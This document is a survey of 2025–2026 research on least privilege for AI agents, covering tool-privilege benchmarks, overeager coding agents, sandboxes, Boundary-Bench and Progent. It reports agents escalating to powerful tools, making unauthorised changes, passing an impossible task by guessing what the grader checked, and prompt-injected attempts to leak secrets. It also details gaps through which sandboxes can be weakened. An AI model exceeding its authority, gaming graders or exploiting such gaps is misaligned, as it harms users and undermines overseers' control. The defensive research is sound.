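An agent can't prefer the less privileged tool if it doesn't know which one that is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios in October 2026 with a label on every tool, which the agent was free to ignore. Each label gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10.

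They ran eight models with no extra information, with privilege labels on the tools, with an instruction to follow least privilege, and with both the labels and the instruction. The instruction also told the agent to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same privilege level, before using a more powerful one. As a control, they replaced the privilege labels with labels in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time.

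Privilege labels reduced early escalation in every model that did it often. On Qwen3.5-397B, the rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. The response-time labels didn't lower the rate significantly on any model, and they raised it by 12.1 percentage points on DeepSeek-v3.2, so the benefit came from the privilege information rather than the extra text.

But labels alone mostly delayed escalation. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three weaker tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. ToolPrivBench's measure doesn't count the second run as over-privileged, even though retrying any of the weaker tools would have worked. With both labels and the instruction, the model retried the first tool and finished the task.

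A stricter measure is therefore the share of scenarios the agent completed without using a powerful tool at all.

| Model | Released | No extra information | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2025 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
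| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Combining the labels with the instruction worked best on five of the eight models. On GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone did better. The instruction tells models to try again, which overcomes the benchmark's main obstacle, so its advantage may be smaller where errors are permanent.

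Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate of early escalation in both studies, but this table shows that it rarely finished the task. In most scenarios, it tried each weaker tool once, received three errors, and stopped to report the failure. A developer might well prefer that to the model using an administrator's override. But its low escalation rate is partly due to giving up, which a benchmark that measured only escalation would not show.

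Parkinson and colleagues also ran the three smaller models without any errors, which Yang and colleagues hadn't done. In those runs, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with early escalation in 56.6% when errors occurred. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. This is good evidence that the errors caused most of the escalation in those two models. Nobody has run the same check on GPT-5.2 or the other large models.

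Llama-3.1-8B shows how much a result can depend on the set-up. Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 55.9%, but the rerun found 12.9% under what should have been similar conditions. In the rerun, the model often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, and did so more often when it was given labels, so its apparent restraint was partly due to these invalid calls. Most of the larger models had results closer to their original ones.

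The labels were unusually good. Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) drafted them, and in every scenario the costs perfectly separated the weaker tools from the powerful ones. An independent rater who labelled 150 of the tools agreed with 82% of the classes, and most of the disagreements involved tools the rater considered more powerful than their labels indicated. Even with 30% of the costs replaced by random numbers, the two small Qwen3 models escalated less than they did without labels. This tolerance for errors makes labels practical, but it also means that models can follow wrong ones. The Model Context Protocol already lets a server attach hints about what its tools do, and a malicious server could describe a dangerous tool as harmless.

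### Staying within an ordinary request

In most overeager actions, the agent has to work out what a request covers rather than choose between labelled tools. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 500 harmless requests. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of the production credentials. A cautious agent deletes the junk files and asks about the rest.

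Qu and colleagues count an action as overeager if the request didn't authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changed something or read sensitive data. Considering deleting a backup without doing it doesn't count. They wrote rules to detect particular violations in each scenario before running any agent, and they recorded both shell commands and the agent's own file edits.

To write such rules, the researchers first have to decide what the user has authorised. If they also state those limits in the prompt, the agent no longer has to infer them, and the benchmark measures whether it can follow a list that users rarely supply.

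Qu and colleagues measured how stating the authorised scope in a prompt affects overeager actions. They ran 76 pairs of prompts, identical except for that statement, in Claude Code with three models. With GLM-4.6 (2025), Claude Code took overeager actions in none of the 76 scenarios when the prompt included the statement, and in 13 (17.1%) when it didn't. Removing the statement raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

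The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound. In the larger benchmark, which also varied the wording, the files and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Regenerating the small set with a different random seed also changed MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the passage from 21.1% to 6.6%.

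For a developer, the same result suggests that spelling out the limits of a task may help, although perhaps not by much.

The main experiment compared four harnesses, with permission checks turned off. Three models ran in all of them.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | MiniMax-M2.7 (2026) | GLM-4.6 (2025) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
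| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Some of these harnesses also ran GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) or Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash (2025).

The choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an overeager action in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code and in 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates in OpenHands to its asking before it continues. The harnesses also differ in other ways, such as the instructions and tools they give the model, so the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. OpenHands didn't complete fewer tasks, but its overeager rates leave out runs that exceeded the time limit.

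These rates show what reaches the approver, or what happens when a developer turns approval off. They don't describe Claude Code as most people now run it, since auto mode would review many of the same actions.

The violation rates are probably somewhat too high. A person relabelled a sample of 50 runs and agreed with only 76% of the violations that the rules had flagged, but found none that the rules had missed. All the disagreements came from one type of scenario, in which a file changes after the agent checks it but before the agent acts. Violations in this type of scenario were among the most frequent in most of the experiment. Researchers must also list the limits in advance, so the method leaves out tasks where reasonable people would disagree about the limits.

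*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same idea to office work, with 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It defines collateral damage as W \ A, where W is the set of changes the agent makes and A is the set the user authorised. This resembles G \ N(t), but it covers the changes an agent made, not the permissions it held, so an agent with far too much access scores perfectly if it doesn't use the excess.

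The eleven models made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Two were from late 2025 (Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2) and nine from 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and its mini version, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.5 Plus). A model's task completion rate was a poor predictor of how often it made unauthorised changes. For example, GPT-5.4 completed 88.1% of tasks and made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 completed 87.6% of tasks and made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs.

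Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but about three quarters of the runs with such a change came from 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, and two emails fit. The agent should ask which one the user means, and the models' instructions said so. For these tasks, the benchmark counts the goal as met whatever the agent does, and it counts any change made before asking as unauthorised, even if the agent happens to pick the right email.

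For the tasks with a clear request, the figure is 4.1%. The published rates imply that when agents failed to meet the goal in those tasks, they made unauthorised changes roughly a third of the time. Many of these changes were therefore errors in doing the task, such as replying to the wrong email, rather than extra help after finishing it. Least privilege could prevent some of them, but only if someone had already identified the right email.

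The models made unauthorised changes about twice as often when the task involved linked items, such as a series of meetings or a customer's email and an internal ticket about the same fault. An agent asked to reply to the customer might also comment on the ticket, which some users would welcome. The paper describes its limits on what an agent may change as an explicit default that others can check, not as the only correct answer.

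Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested in all of these benchmarks, and its rank varied widely. It had the lowest rate of the eleven models in ToolPrivBench, a middling rate (12.4%) in the office tasks, and the highest rate of the three models compared in Claude Code. The rates measure different things, but the change in rank suggests that a model's skill at choosing a low-privilege tool does little to predict whether it will leave a user's other files alone.

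### Training models to use less authority

Yang and colleagues also tried to train this tendency out of three small Qwen3 models from 2025. They first trained the models on examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning on new scenarios. The reward was 1 for finishing with only weaker tools, 0.3 for trying all the weaker tools before using a powerful one, and −1 for using a powerful one too early, with small adjustments for length and efficiency.

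Training reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0%. Its scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use barely changed. The two versions of Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. The training scenarios were new, but they followed the same design as the test, including the error that disappears on a second attempt, so the models may have learned this pattern as much as a preference for weaker tools.

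Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model from 2026 with 4 billion parameters, in an environment where its commands had real effects. Commands ran in an isolated container or on resettable MCP services. A program outside the model examined each action before it ran and again afterwards, and scored it from 0 to 1 on each of six scales:

- changing data
- running code
- reaching beyond the environment
- reading secrets
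- affecting a wide area
- leaving lasting changes

Let z be the highest score the agent reaches on each scale during a task, and r the score that the researchers consider sufficient for that task. The excess on each scale is

max(z − r, 0).

Suppose a task allows 0.5 for changing data and 0 for reading secrets. An agent that reaches 0.3 for changing data and 0.6 for reading secrets has an excess of 0 on the first scale and 0.6 on the second. Staying below the first limit doesn't offset exceeding the second. Blocked actions still count toward the penalty, because the aim is to change what the model attempts. The reward combines this penalty with credit for completing the task and gathering enough evidence, so a model can't do well just by refusing to act.

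The researchers used 1,500 tasks for training and 500 others for evaluation. Across 2,896 runs, excess-authority errors fell from 132 (4.56%) to 23 (0.79%). The share of runs that succeeded without such an error rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Most of that increase came from completing more tasks, since excess-authority errors were uncommon from the start. The gains extended to 200 tasks of kinds not included in training.

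Those figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test of 206 tasks, the chosen run succeeded safely 97.63% of the time, and the other two reached about 86%. All three improved on the untrained model's 61.65%, but a team that trained only once would be more likely to get a result like the weaker two. The 206 tasks were among the 500 in the final evaluation, so the researchers chose the best run using some of the same tasks they then reported results on.

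Tu and Tu wrote the tasks, decided how much authority each one needed, and built the program that checked the results. A model trained this way learns their judgement of how much authority is sufficient. Their tests can't show whether developers would agree with that judgement, or whether the model would keep applying it during a long session in a large, untidy project.

They conclude that such training is a useful extra layer of control but doesn't replace permission gates and sandboxing. The 23 remaining errors, about one in every 126 runs, support that view, because a model with full access to a developer's account could do serious damage with a single error. An enforced limit applies however the model was trained, but it may stop useful work. *Permission Denied* (2026) investigates this problem by running 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies.

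## Tests of operating-system sandboxes: what they block and what they cost

*Permission Denied* tests agents under limits that the operating system enforces on every process the agents start. Claude Code and Codex build their own sandboxes from similar operating-system features.

### How a sandbox limits files, network and privilege

On Linux, both products use bubblewrap, a tool based on namespaces. A namespace gives a process and its children a separate view of one part of the system. Bubblewrap can use namespaces to make the project folder writable and all other files read-only, and to remove all network access.

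According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also uses seccomp, which blocks certain kinds of system calls (a program's requests to the kernel, for example to open a file). Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Docker's background service accepts commands through one of these sockets, and Anthropic warns that access to it effectively gives a sandboxed command access to the whole machine. This access is equivalent to admin permission, as is membership of the `docker` group.

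*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier Linux version of Codex that used Landlock instead of bubblewrap. Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a process restrict which files it and its children can use. On macOS, Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt, which checks each operation against a profile that the harness supplies. Codex has a sandbox for native Windows, but Claude Code does not.

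A command that became root could remove the file and network limits, so on Linux, Codex sets the kernel flag `no_new_privs`, which stops a process and its children from gaining rights by starting another program. `sudo` normally starts with root's rights, but under this flag it has only the user's, so a sandboxed command couldn't have used the 2025 `sudo` flaw to become root.

Some commands need the internet, for instance to download a package. Claude Code sends their traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, where the commands can't alter or stop it. The proxy checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. Programs that don't use the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed host. Codex offers a similar proxy for users who turn network access on. When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it doesn't allow open network access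 and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it relies on the host name that the command supplies. Anthropic acknowledges that a program could disguise its real destination and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com could let data out.

### Child processes and the sandbox's own settings

Limits must apply to child processes because a command such as `npm test` runs code that the agent may have just written. If the limits covered only the first process, the agent could avoid them by putting the forbidden action in a test. Child processes inherit namespaces, seccomp filters and Seatbelt profiles, so the harness doesn't have to predict what `npm test` will start.

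The sandbox's limits apply to a program only if a sandboxed process starts it. Claude Code's hooks, file tools and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. To put them all under one set of limits, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or a separate sandbox.

The sandbox must also stop the agent from changing the policy that limits it, as Copilot's agent once could. Claude Code's sandbox prevents commands from writing to the project's Claude Code settings, hooks and list of MCP servers, even though the rest of the project folder is writable. It also protects shell start-up files and Git hooks, which other programs might later run outside the sandbox. A user can't exempt one of these paths without turning off all the file limits. Codex makes the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only.

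These protections cover a fixed list of names inside a writable folder, so they can't stop an agent from changing a build script that the developer later runs without a sandbox.

Settings supplied by a repository can also weaken a sandbox. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could override a user's decision to stop it from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without one by default, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default, though another setting makes it exit instead.

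### A profile for fixing a failing test

For a JavaScript project whose packages are already installed, this sandbox profile comes close to what fixing a test needs:

| Access | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The project; Node (which runs the code); system programs and libraries | The rest of the home folder, including private keys, cloud credentials and other projects |
| Writable | Source and test files; the test-output folder; a temporary folder | The list of dependencies, installed packages, Git hooks and agent settings |
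| Reachable | Servers that the tests start themselves | Every internet host and other services on the machine |
| Environment variables | Those the tests need | Access tokens and passwords |

The harness must contact Anthropic's servers to reach the model, but it does so from outside the sandbox, so the test commands need no internet access.

Claude Code's defaults are much broader than this profile. To match it, the developer would have to block reads from the home folder, make the dependency list and installed packages read-only, and remove tokens from the environment. If the list of allowed domains is empty and strictly enforced, connections fail without a prompt. The developer should also turn off unsandboxed retries, because a saved rule for `npm test` would approve them.

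Claude Code adds the file restrictions in its permission rules to the sandbox, so a rule against reading a password file blocks both the agent's file tools and any test that tries to open the file.

The profile may still omit something the task needs. If Node is installed in the home folder, the developer has to make that folder readable. Tests that use a database already running on the machine will fail on Linux, because a sandboxed command can't connect directly to services outside its network namespace. The developer could have the tests start a temporary database inside the sandbox, or approve running that one command outside it. If a test fails because a package is missing, the agent can't install the package without more access.

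### What strict limits cost in Boundary-Bench

*Permission Denied*, a paper by researchers at Accomplish AI, introduces Boundary-Bench to measure how much such limits disrupt ordinary work. Boundary-Bench applies three security policies to the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, an existing benchmark of command-line work.

| Policy | Account | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Root | Writable | Open |
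| Non-root | Ordinary user who can't gain root access | Writable where the account allows | Open |
| Strictest | Ordinary user, with `no_new_privs` and other limits on privilege | Read-only outside the project, temporary folders and the harness's own folders | 205 domains commonly used in software development |

The strictest policy was based on a catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. The agents were not told about any policy, so an agent that reached a limit received only an ordinary error, such as "read-only file system". Checks before each run confirmed that the limits worked.

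The study paired each of twelve models with a harness. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and the other four in Terminus-2, an open harness. Each pair tried every task three times under each policy, for a total of 9,612 scored runs (12 models × 89 tasks × 3 attempts × 3 policies). Costs in the table are for one attempt at all 89 tasks.

| Model | Success, control | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Cost, control | Cost, strictest | Cost increase |
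|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | $24.60 | $30.27 | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | $123.44 | $164.23 | 33.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | $316.44 | $375.30 | 18.6% |
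| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | $215.26 | $290.11 | 34.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | $24.93 | $36.62 | 46.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | $30.12 | $39.40 | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | $19.82 | $26.63 | 34.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | $19.34 | $26.26 | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 | 167.3% |

Under the strictest policy, every pair completed fewer tasks and cost more. The drop in success rate ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Costs rose by far the most for Grok 4.5 and the least for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose success rate fell by 18.0 points. With only three attempts per task, small differences between pairs may be due to chance.

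Removing root access caused most of the drop in success. Average success fell from 73.7% to 61.4% when the agents became ordinary users, and then to 59.4% under the strictest policy. Coding agents on developers' machines don't usually run as root, so the later drop of two points may be closer to what those developers would see. But a task that failed without root couldn't fail again when the researchers added the network and file limits, so those limits might have lowered success more if they had been applied first.

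#### Impossible tasks and faulty graders

Some failures are due more to the benchmark than to the agents. The researchers showed that 82 of the 89 tasks were still solvable under the strictest policy. For 50 of them, Terminal-Bench's own solution worked unchanged. For the other 32, they wrote new solutions that stayed within the policy, for example by installing tools in the project folder.

The policy ruled out the remaining seven tasks. Six require changing parts of the system that the policy makes read-only, for example by installing a program in a system folder. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, which isn't among the permitted domains. Even so, 13 runs passed that task by giving the expected number without access to the data, because the grader checked only the answer.

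Five graders, the programs that decide whether a run succeeded, looked for tools only where root would normally install them. On one task, agents built the database program SQLite in the folder named in the instructions, but the grader failed all 36 runs under the strictest policy. After the researchers corrected it, 29 passed. A similar correction changed seven runs of another task from fail to pass, and corrections to the other three graders changed no results.

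The success rates in the table include the seven impossible tasks and use the original graders. On the 82 solvable tasks with corrected graders, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. This 7.4-point drop is about half the 14.3-point drop on all 89 tasks. The smaller drop better reflects how well agents adapt to the limits, but a company that needed the seven excluded tasks would have to loosen its policy or do them another way.

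#### How blocked agents behaved

| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Control | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Agents rarely gave up when they met a limit. About 59% of the added failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. Successful runs with restrictions also took longer and used 26% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than successful unrestricted runs of the same tasks by the same pairs.

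To find out why costs rose, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, 100 times each with the strictest policy and 100 times each without it. Under the policy, success stayed near 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other, while the median cost roughly tripled on both. After reading all 200 restricted runs, they attributed almost all of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building missing tools from source. ToolPrivBench found that agents often responded to errors by using more powerful tools, but here the operating system limited them to permitted actions.

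Under the strictest policy, agents hit at least one limit in 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records. Runs that hit a network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections. Package installers often retry automatically, so the model may not have chosen many of those attempts.

A company can estimate which work a proposed policy will disrupt by running known solutions under it before any agent uses it. On the 50 tasks whose original solutions still worked, the success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed new solutions, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, so this check would identify most of the likely problems.

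Boundary-Bench measures how much security limits hinder agents, but not how well those limits protect anything. Its strictest policy lets agents read any file that account permissions allow, so it prevents changes to files much better than it keeps secrets from being read. The permitted domains include GitHub and Amazon's cloud storage, where an attacker could use an account to receive stolen data. The results come from a single benchmark, whose tasks assume root access more often than most programming does.

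### When a build needs files the agent must not read

A sandbox can cause a different problem when one of the agent's child processes needs access that the agent shouldn't have. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes this conflict in software that simulates fluid flow. Some of the source files contain unpublished or licensed methods, so their text must not reach the model, which runs on a vendor's computers. But the agent has to build the program to test its changes, and the compiler has to read those files to build it.

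When an agent's shell starts a compiler, the compiler runs under the same account and inherits the agent's sandbox rules, so a rule that blocks or allows a file applies to both. This inheritance stops the agent from escaping through a child process, but it also prevents the agent from giving the compiler access to a file that the compiler legitimately needs and the agent is denied.

Roy listed fifteen ways the contents of a protected file could reach the model and checked them against the permission rules and sandbox in one Claude Code installation. Both covered two of the routes, the sandbox alone covered seven, and the permission rules alone covered one. Neither covered the other five, which involved build steps, compiler output, the project's version history, hooks and MCP servers.

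The classification relies mostly on documentation and reasoning. Roy observed refusals on only two routes, didn't run the other thirteen, and had no second person check the classification. The count therefore shows gaps in one set of rules but doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

The same installation also shows the limits of blocking commands by name. Over five weeks, Roy expanded the deny list from 14 rules to 586. The final revision added no new commands, but it fixed 15 that the list had blocked for the protected folder but not for a separate protected file.

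A machine's administrator can use SELinux, a Linux security system, to set kernel rules that distinguish between programs, but ordinary users can't. Even with such a rule, the agent could learn part of a protected file from an error message that quotes it.

Roy suggests a more practical approximation, in which a second account holds the protected files and runs a fixed build procedure. The agent submits its changes and receives a filtered result. A filter that returns only "pass" or "fail" gives the agent little information for fixing a failed build, but the full error message may reveal protected code. This arrangement suits files that rarely change, because the agent can't help edit them.

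### Argument checks compared with operating-system limits

Many harnesses check a tool call's arguments before running it. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) compared a simple check of this kind with a sandbox that made protected files read-only and blocked the network. They used small repository tasks, some with a planted instruction to leak a fake secret or change a protected file.

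They also tested a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that delivers requests to approved services. One version checked only each request's destination, and another also checked for complete lines from the file containing the secret. The table lists results from the first round of tests (110 runs) before those from the second (300 runs).

| Controls | Attack runs with harm | Ordinary runs completed |
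|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14; 12 of 36 | 8 of 8; 24 of 24 |
| Argument check | 2 of 14; 6 of 36 | 8 of 8; 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14; 0 of 36 | 6 of 8; 12 of 24 |
| Argument check, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14; 4 of 36 | 8 of 8; 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for secret lines | 0 of 14; 2 of 36 | 8 of 8; 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented every observed harm, but every ordinary task that needed to upload a report failed. The mediator restored those uploads but also delivered secrets to the approved service. The check for complete lines stopped some of these leaks but missed a secret sent without the rest of its line. Approving a destination doesn't prevent an agent from sending secrets there, and the domain lists in Claude Code and Codex have the same limitation.

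In a separate test, an instruction to change a protected file used another name for it. The argument check missed the change, but the operating system blocked it because the limit applied to the file itself. The argument check's error resembles that of the products in GhostApproval, which checked a link's name instead of its target.

The sample is too small to estimate how often these defences would fail in real use. Singh and Srinivasa used one model, wrote the tasks themselves and ran each combination only twice. With no harm in 14 runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 19%. That figure assumes the runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same task aren't. The study does show how a delivery route can reopen access that a sandbox had closed.

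### Credentials inside the sandbox

A local sandbox can stop an agent from contacting a remote service, but it can't narrow what a credential allows once the agent reaches that service. If the task at PocketOS had required access to Railway, a sandbox that let the agent connect and use the token would also have let it delete the production database.

Containers have the same limitation. OpenAI warns that if a user turns off Codex's sandbox and approvals inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex credentials. Codex's cloud service reduces this risk by making configured secrets available during setup and removing them before the agent starts. The agent then can't do tasks that need those secrets, such as migrating a remote database.

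Claude Code can instead hide a credential from the commands that use it. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value when it sends a request to a permitted host. This makes the credential harder to steal, but the request still has all the credential's permissions. A command given only a placeholder for a Railway token could still delete a volume. To prevent that without blocking access to Railway, the developer needs either a token that can't delete volumes or a check on each request before it reaches Railway.

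## Tests of rules on single tool calls and of short-lived credentials

A check on each request can stop an agent from taking an action that its token permits, but agent frameworks often lack one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default don't check whether each call is authorised.

### Progent's rules

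Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that adds this check between an agent and its tools. They revised the paper in May 2026. Each Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, sets conditions on the arguments, and states what happens after a refusal:

allow *tool* when {*conditions*}, fallback *action*

A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules and refuses any call that no rule covers. This check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. After a refusal, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

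An organisation, a developer or a user can write generic rules that apply to every task, and no later rule can allow what these rules forbid. A language model writes the rules for a particular task from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker might control.

### A rule set for one pull request

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a date error in the repository `acme/shop` and open a pull request. The agent reaches GitHub only through typed tools, which take named arguments of a fixed kind. In Progent's language, a suitable rule set might contain these five rules:

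| Effect | Tool | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Read a file | The repository is `acme/shop` |
| Allow | Create a branch | The repository is `acme/shop` and the branch name starts with `agent/` |
| Forbid | Commit a file | The path is inside `.github/` |
| Allow | Commit a file | The repository is `acme/shop` and the branch name starts with `agent/` |
| Allow | Open a pull request | The repository is `acme/shop`, the source branch starts with `agent/` and the target is `main` |

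Files in the `.github` folder can define jobs that GitHub runs automatically. A commit to that folder may also match the allow rule for commits, but Progent applies the forbid rule first. No rule covers merging the pull request, deleting a branch or changing who can access the repository, so Progent would refuse all three. A person decides whether to accept the change the agent proposes.

Small mistakes in the conditions can give the agent too much access. For example, a pattern that matches `acme/shop` anywhere in the repository's name would also allow commits to `acme/shop-backup`. The rules also don't restrict the text of the pull request, so the agent could copy a password from the repository into it. They apply only to these tools, so an agent that also had a shell and a GitHub token could bypass them.

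### How the rules change during a task

An agent often discovers what a task needs only after starting it. After each tool call, a model uses the user's request and the call, but not the call's result, to assess whether the rules might need an update. If so, it reads the result and proposes new rules.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically if

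A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P refuses. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the two policies for every possible set of arguments.

In the pull request example, the agent might create a branch called `agent/fix-dates`. Progent could then limit commits to that branch without anyone's approval. But if a bug report blamed a shared library in `acme/dates`, letting the agent change that repository would expand its permissions. The solver would detect the expansion, but not whether the report was honest or written by an attacker. Somebody would have to decide, as with any permission prompt, although less often. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates expanded permissions.

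*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because planted text in a tool result could lead it to relax its rules, and because its guarantees depend on correct policies. The critique seems to describe an earlier version of Progent. The solver now prevents Progent from relaxing the rules without approval, but it can't verify that the initial rules were right.

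*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes that agents consider privilege while they plan, not only when they reach a limit while acting. This might reduce requests for more privilege. Parkinson and colleagues tested a similar signal by labelling tools with how much privilege each one uses. The labels reduced early escalation but often only delayed it.

### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks built by other researchers. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work such as email, with malicious instructions planted in the data that tools return. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten other scenarios. GPT-4o (2024) powered the agent and wrote the rules. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of AgentDojo tests without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

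In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the initial rules, which reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. But Progent assumed that this reviewer was security-conscious and would reject any attempt to add a malicious address, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary users.

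On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Handwritten rules stopped these attacks too. Shi and colleagues knew which tools to trust when they wrote the rules, so this result shows what the language can express. An administrator without that knowledge might do worse.

Progent also reduced attacks to around 1% in OpenHands, a coding agent. But OpenHands used AgentDojo's office tools in that test, and Progent connected through a proxy that can't check an agent's built-in tools. The test therefore provides no evidence about shell commands or edits to source code.

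Shi and colleagues report that Progent largely preserved the agent's ability to finish tasks. In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) found a larger drop in completed tasks when they ran Progent's released code with GPT-4o. Without attacks, the agent completed 66 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Progent and 79 with no protection. Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's model often limited arguments to values it had predicted, which blocked legitimate calls with other values.

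Suresh and Gao's results imply that more than 5% of attacks succeeded against Progent with GPT-4o, compared with 1.0% in the original test by Shi and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from two travel attacks that Shi and colleagues excluded as unrealistic and the rerun restored. The comparison needs independent confirmation because Suresh and Gao developed a competing system, AgentCap, and ran each condition only once.

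### MiniScope: the smallest set of existing permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from permissions that online services already define, called OAuth scopes. A scope is a named group of actions, such as reading a user's email, that the user can allow another program to perform. MiniScope treats a scope as more sensitive if it allows more tools. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope uses integer programming to select the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every tool in the plan.

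Suppose MiniScope weights each scope by the number of tools it allows. For a plan to read and send email, it would choose a reading scope with two tools and a sending scope with one, for a total weight of 3, over a full-access scope with six tools. It then prompts the user to approve any chosen scopes they haven't already granted, and checks each call against the approved scopes. The user's credentials stay outside the agent.

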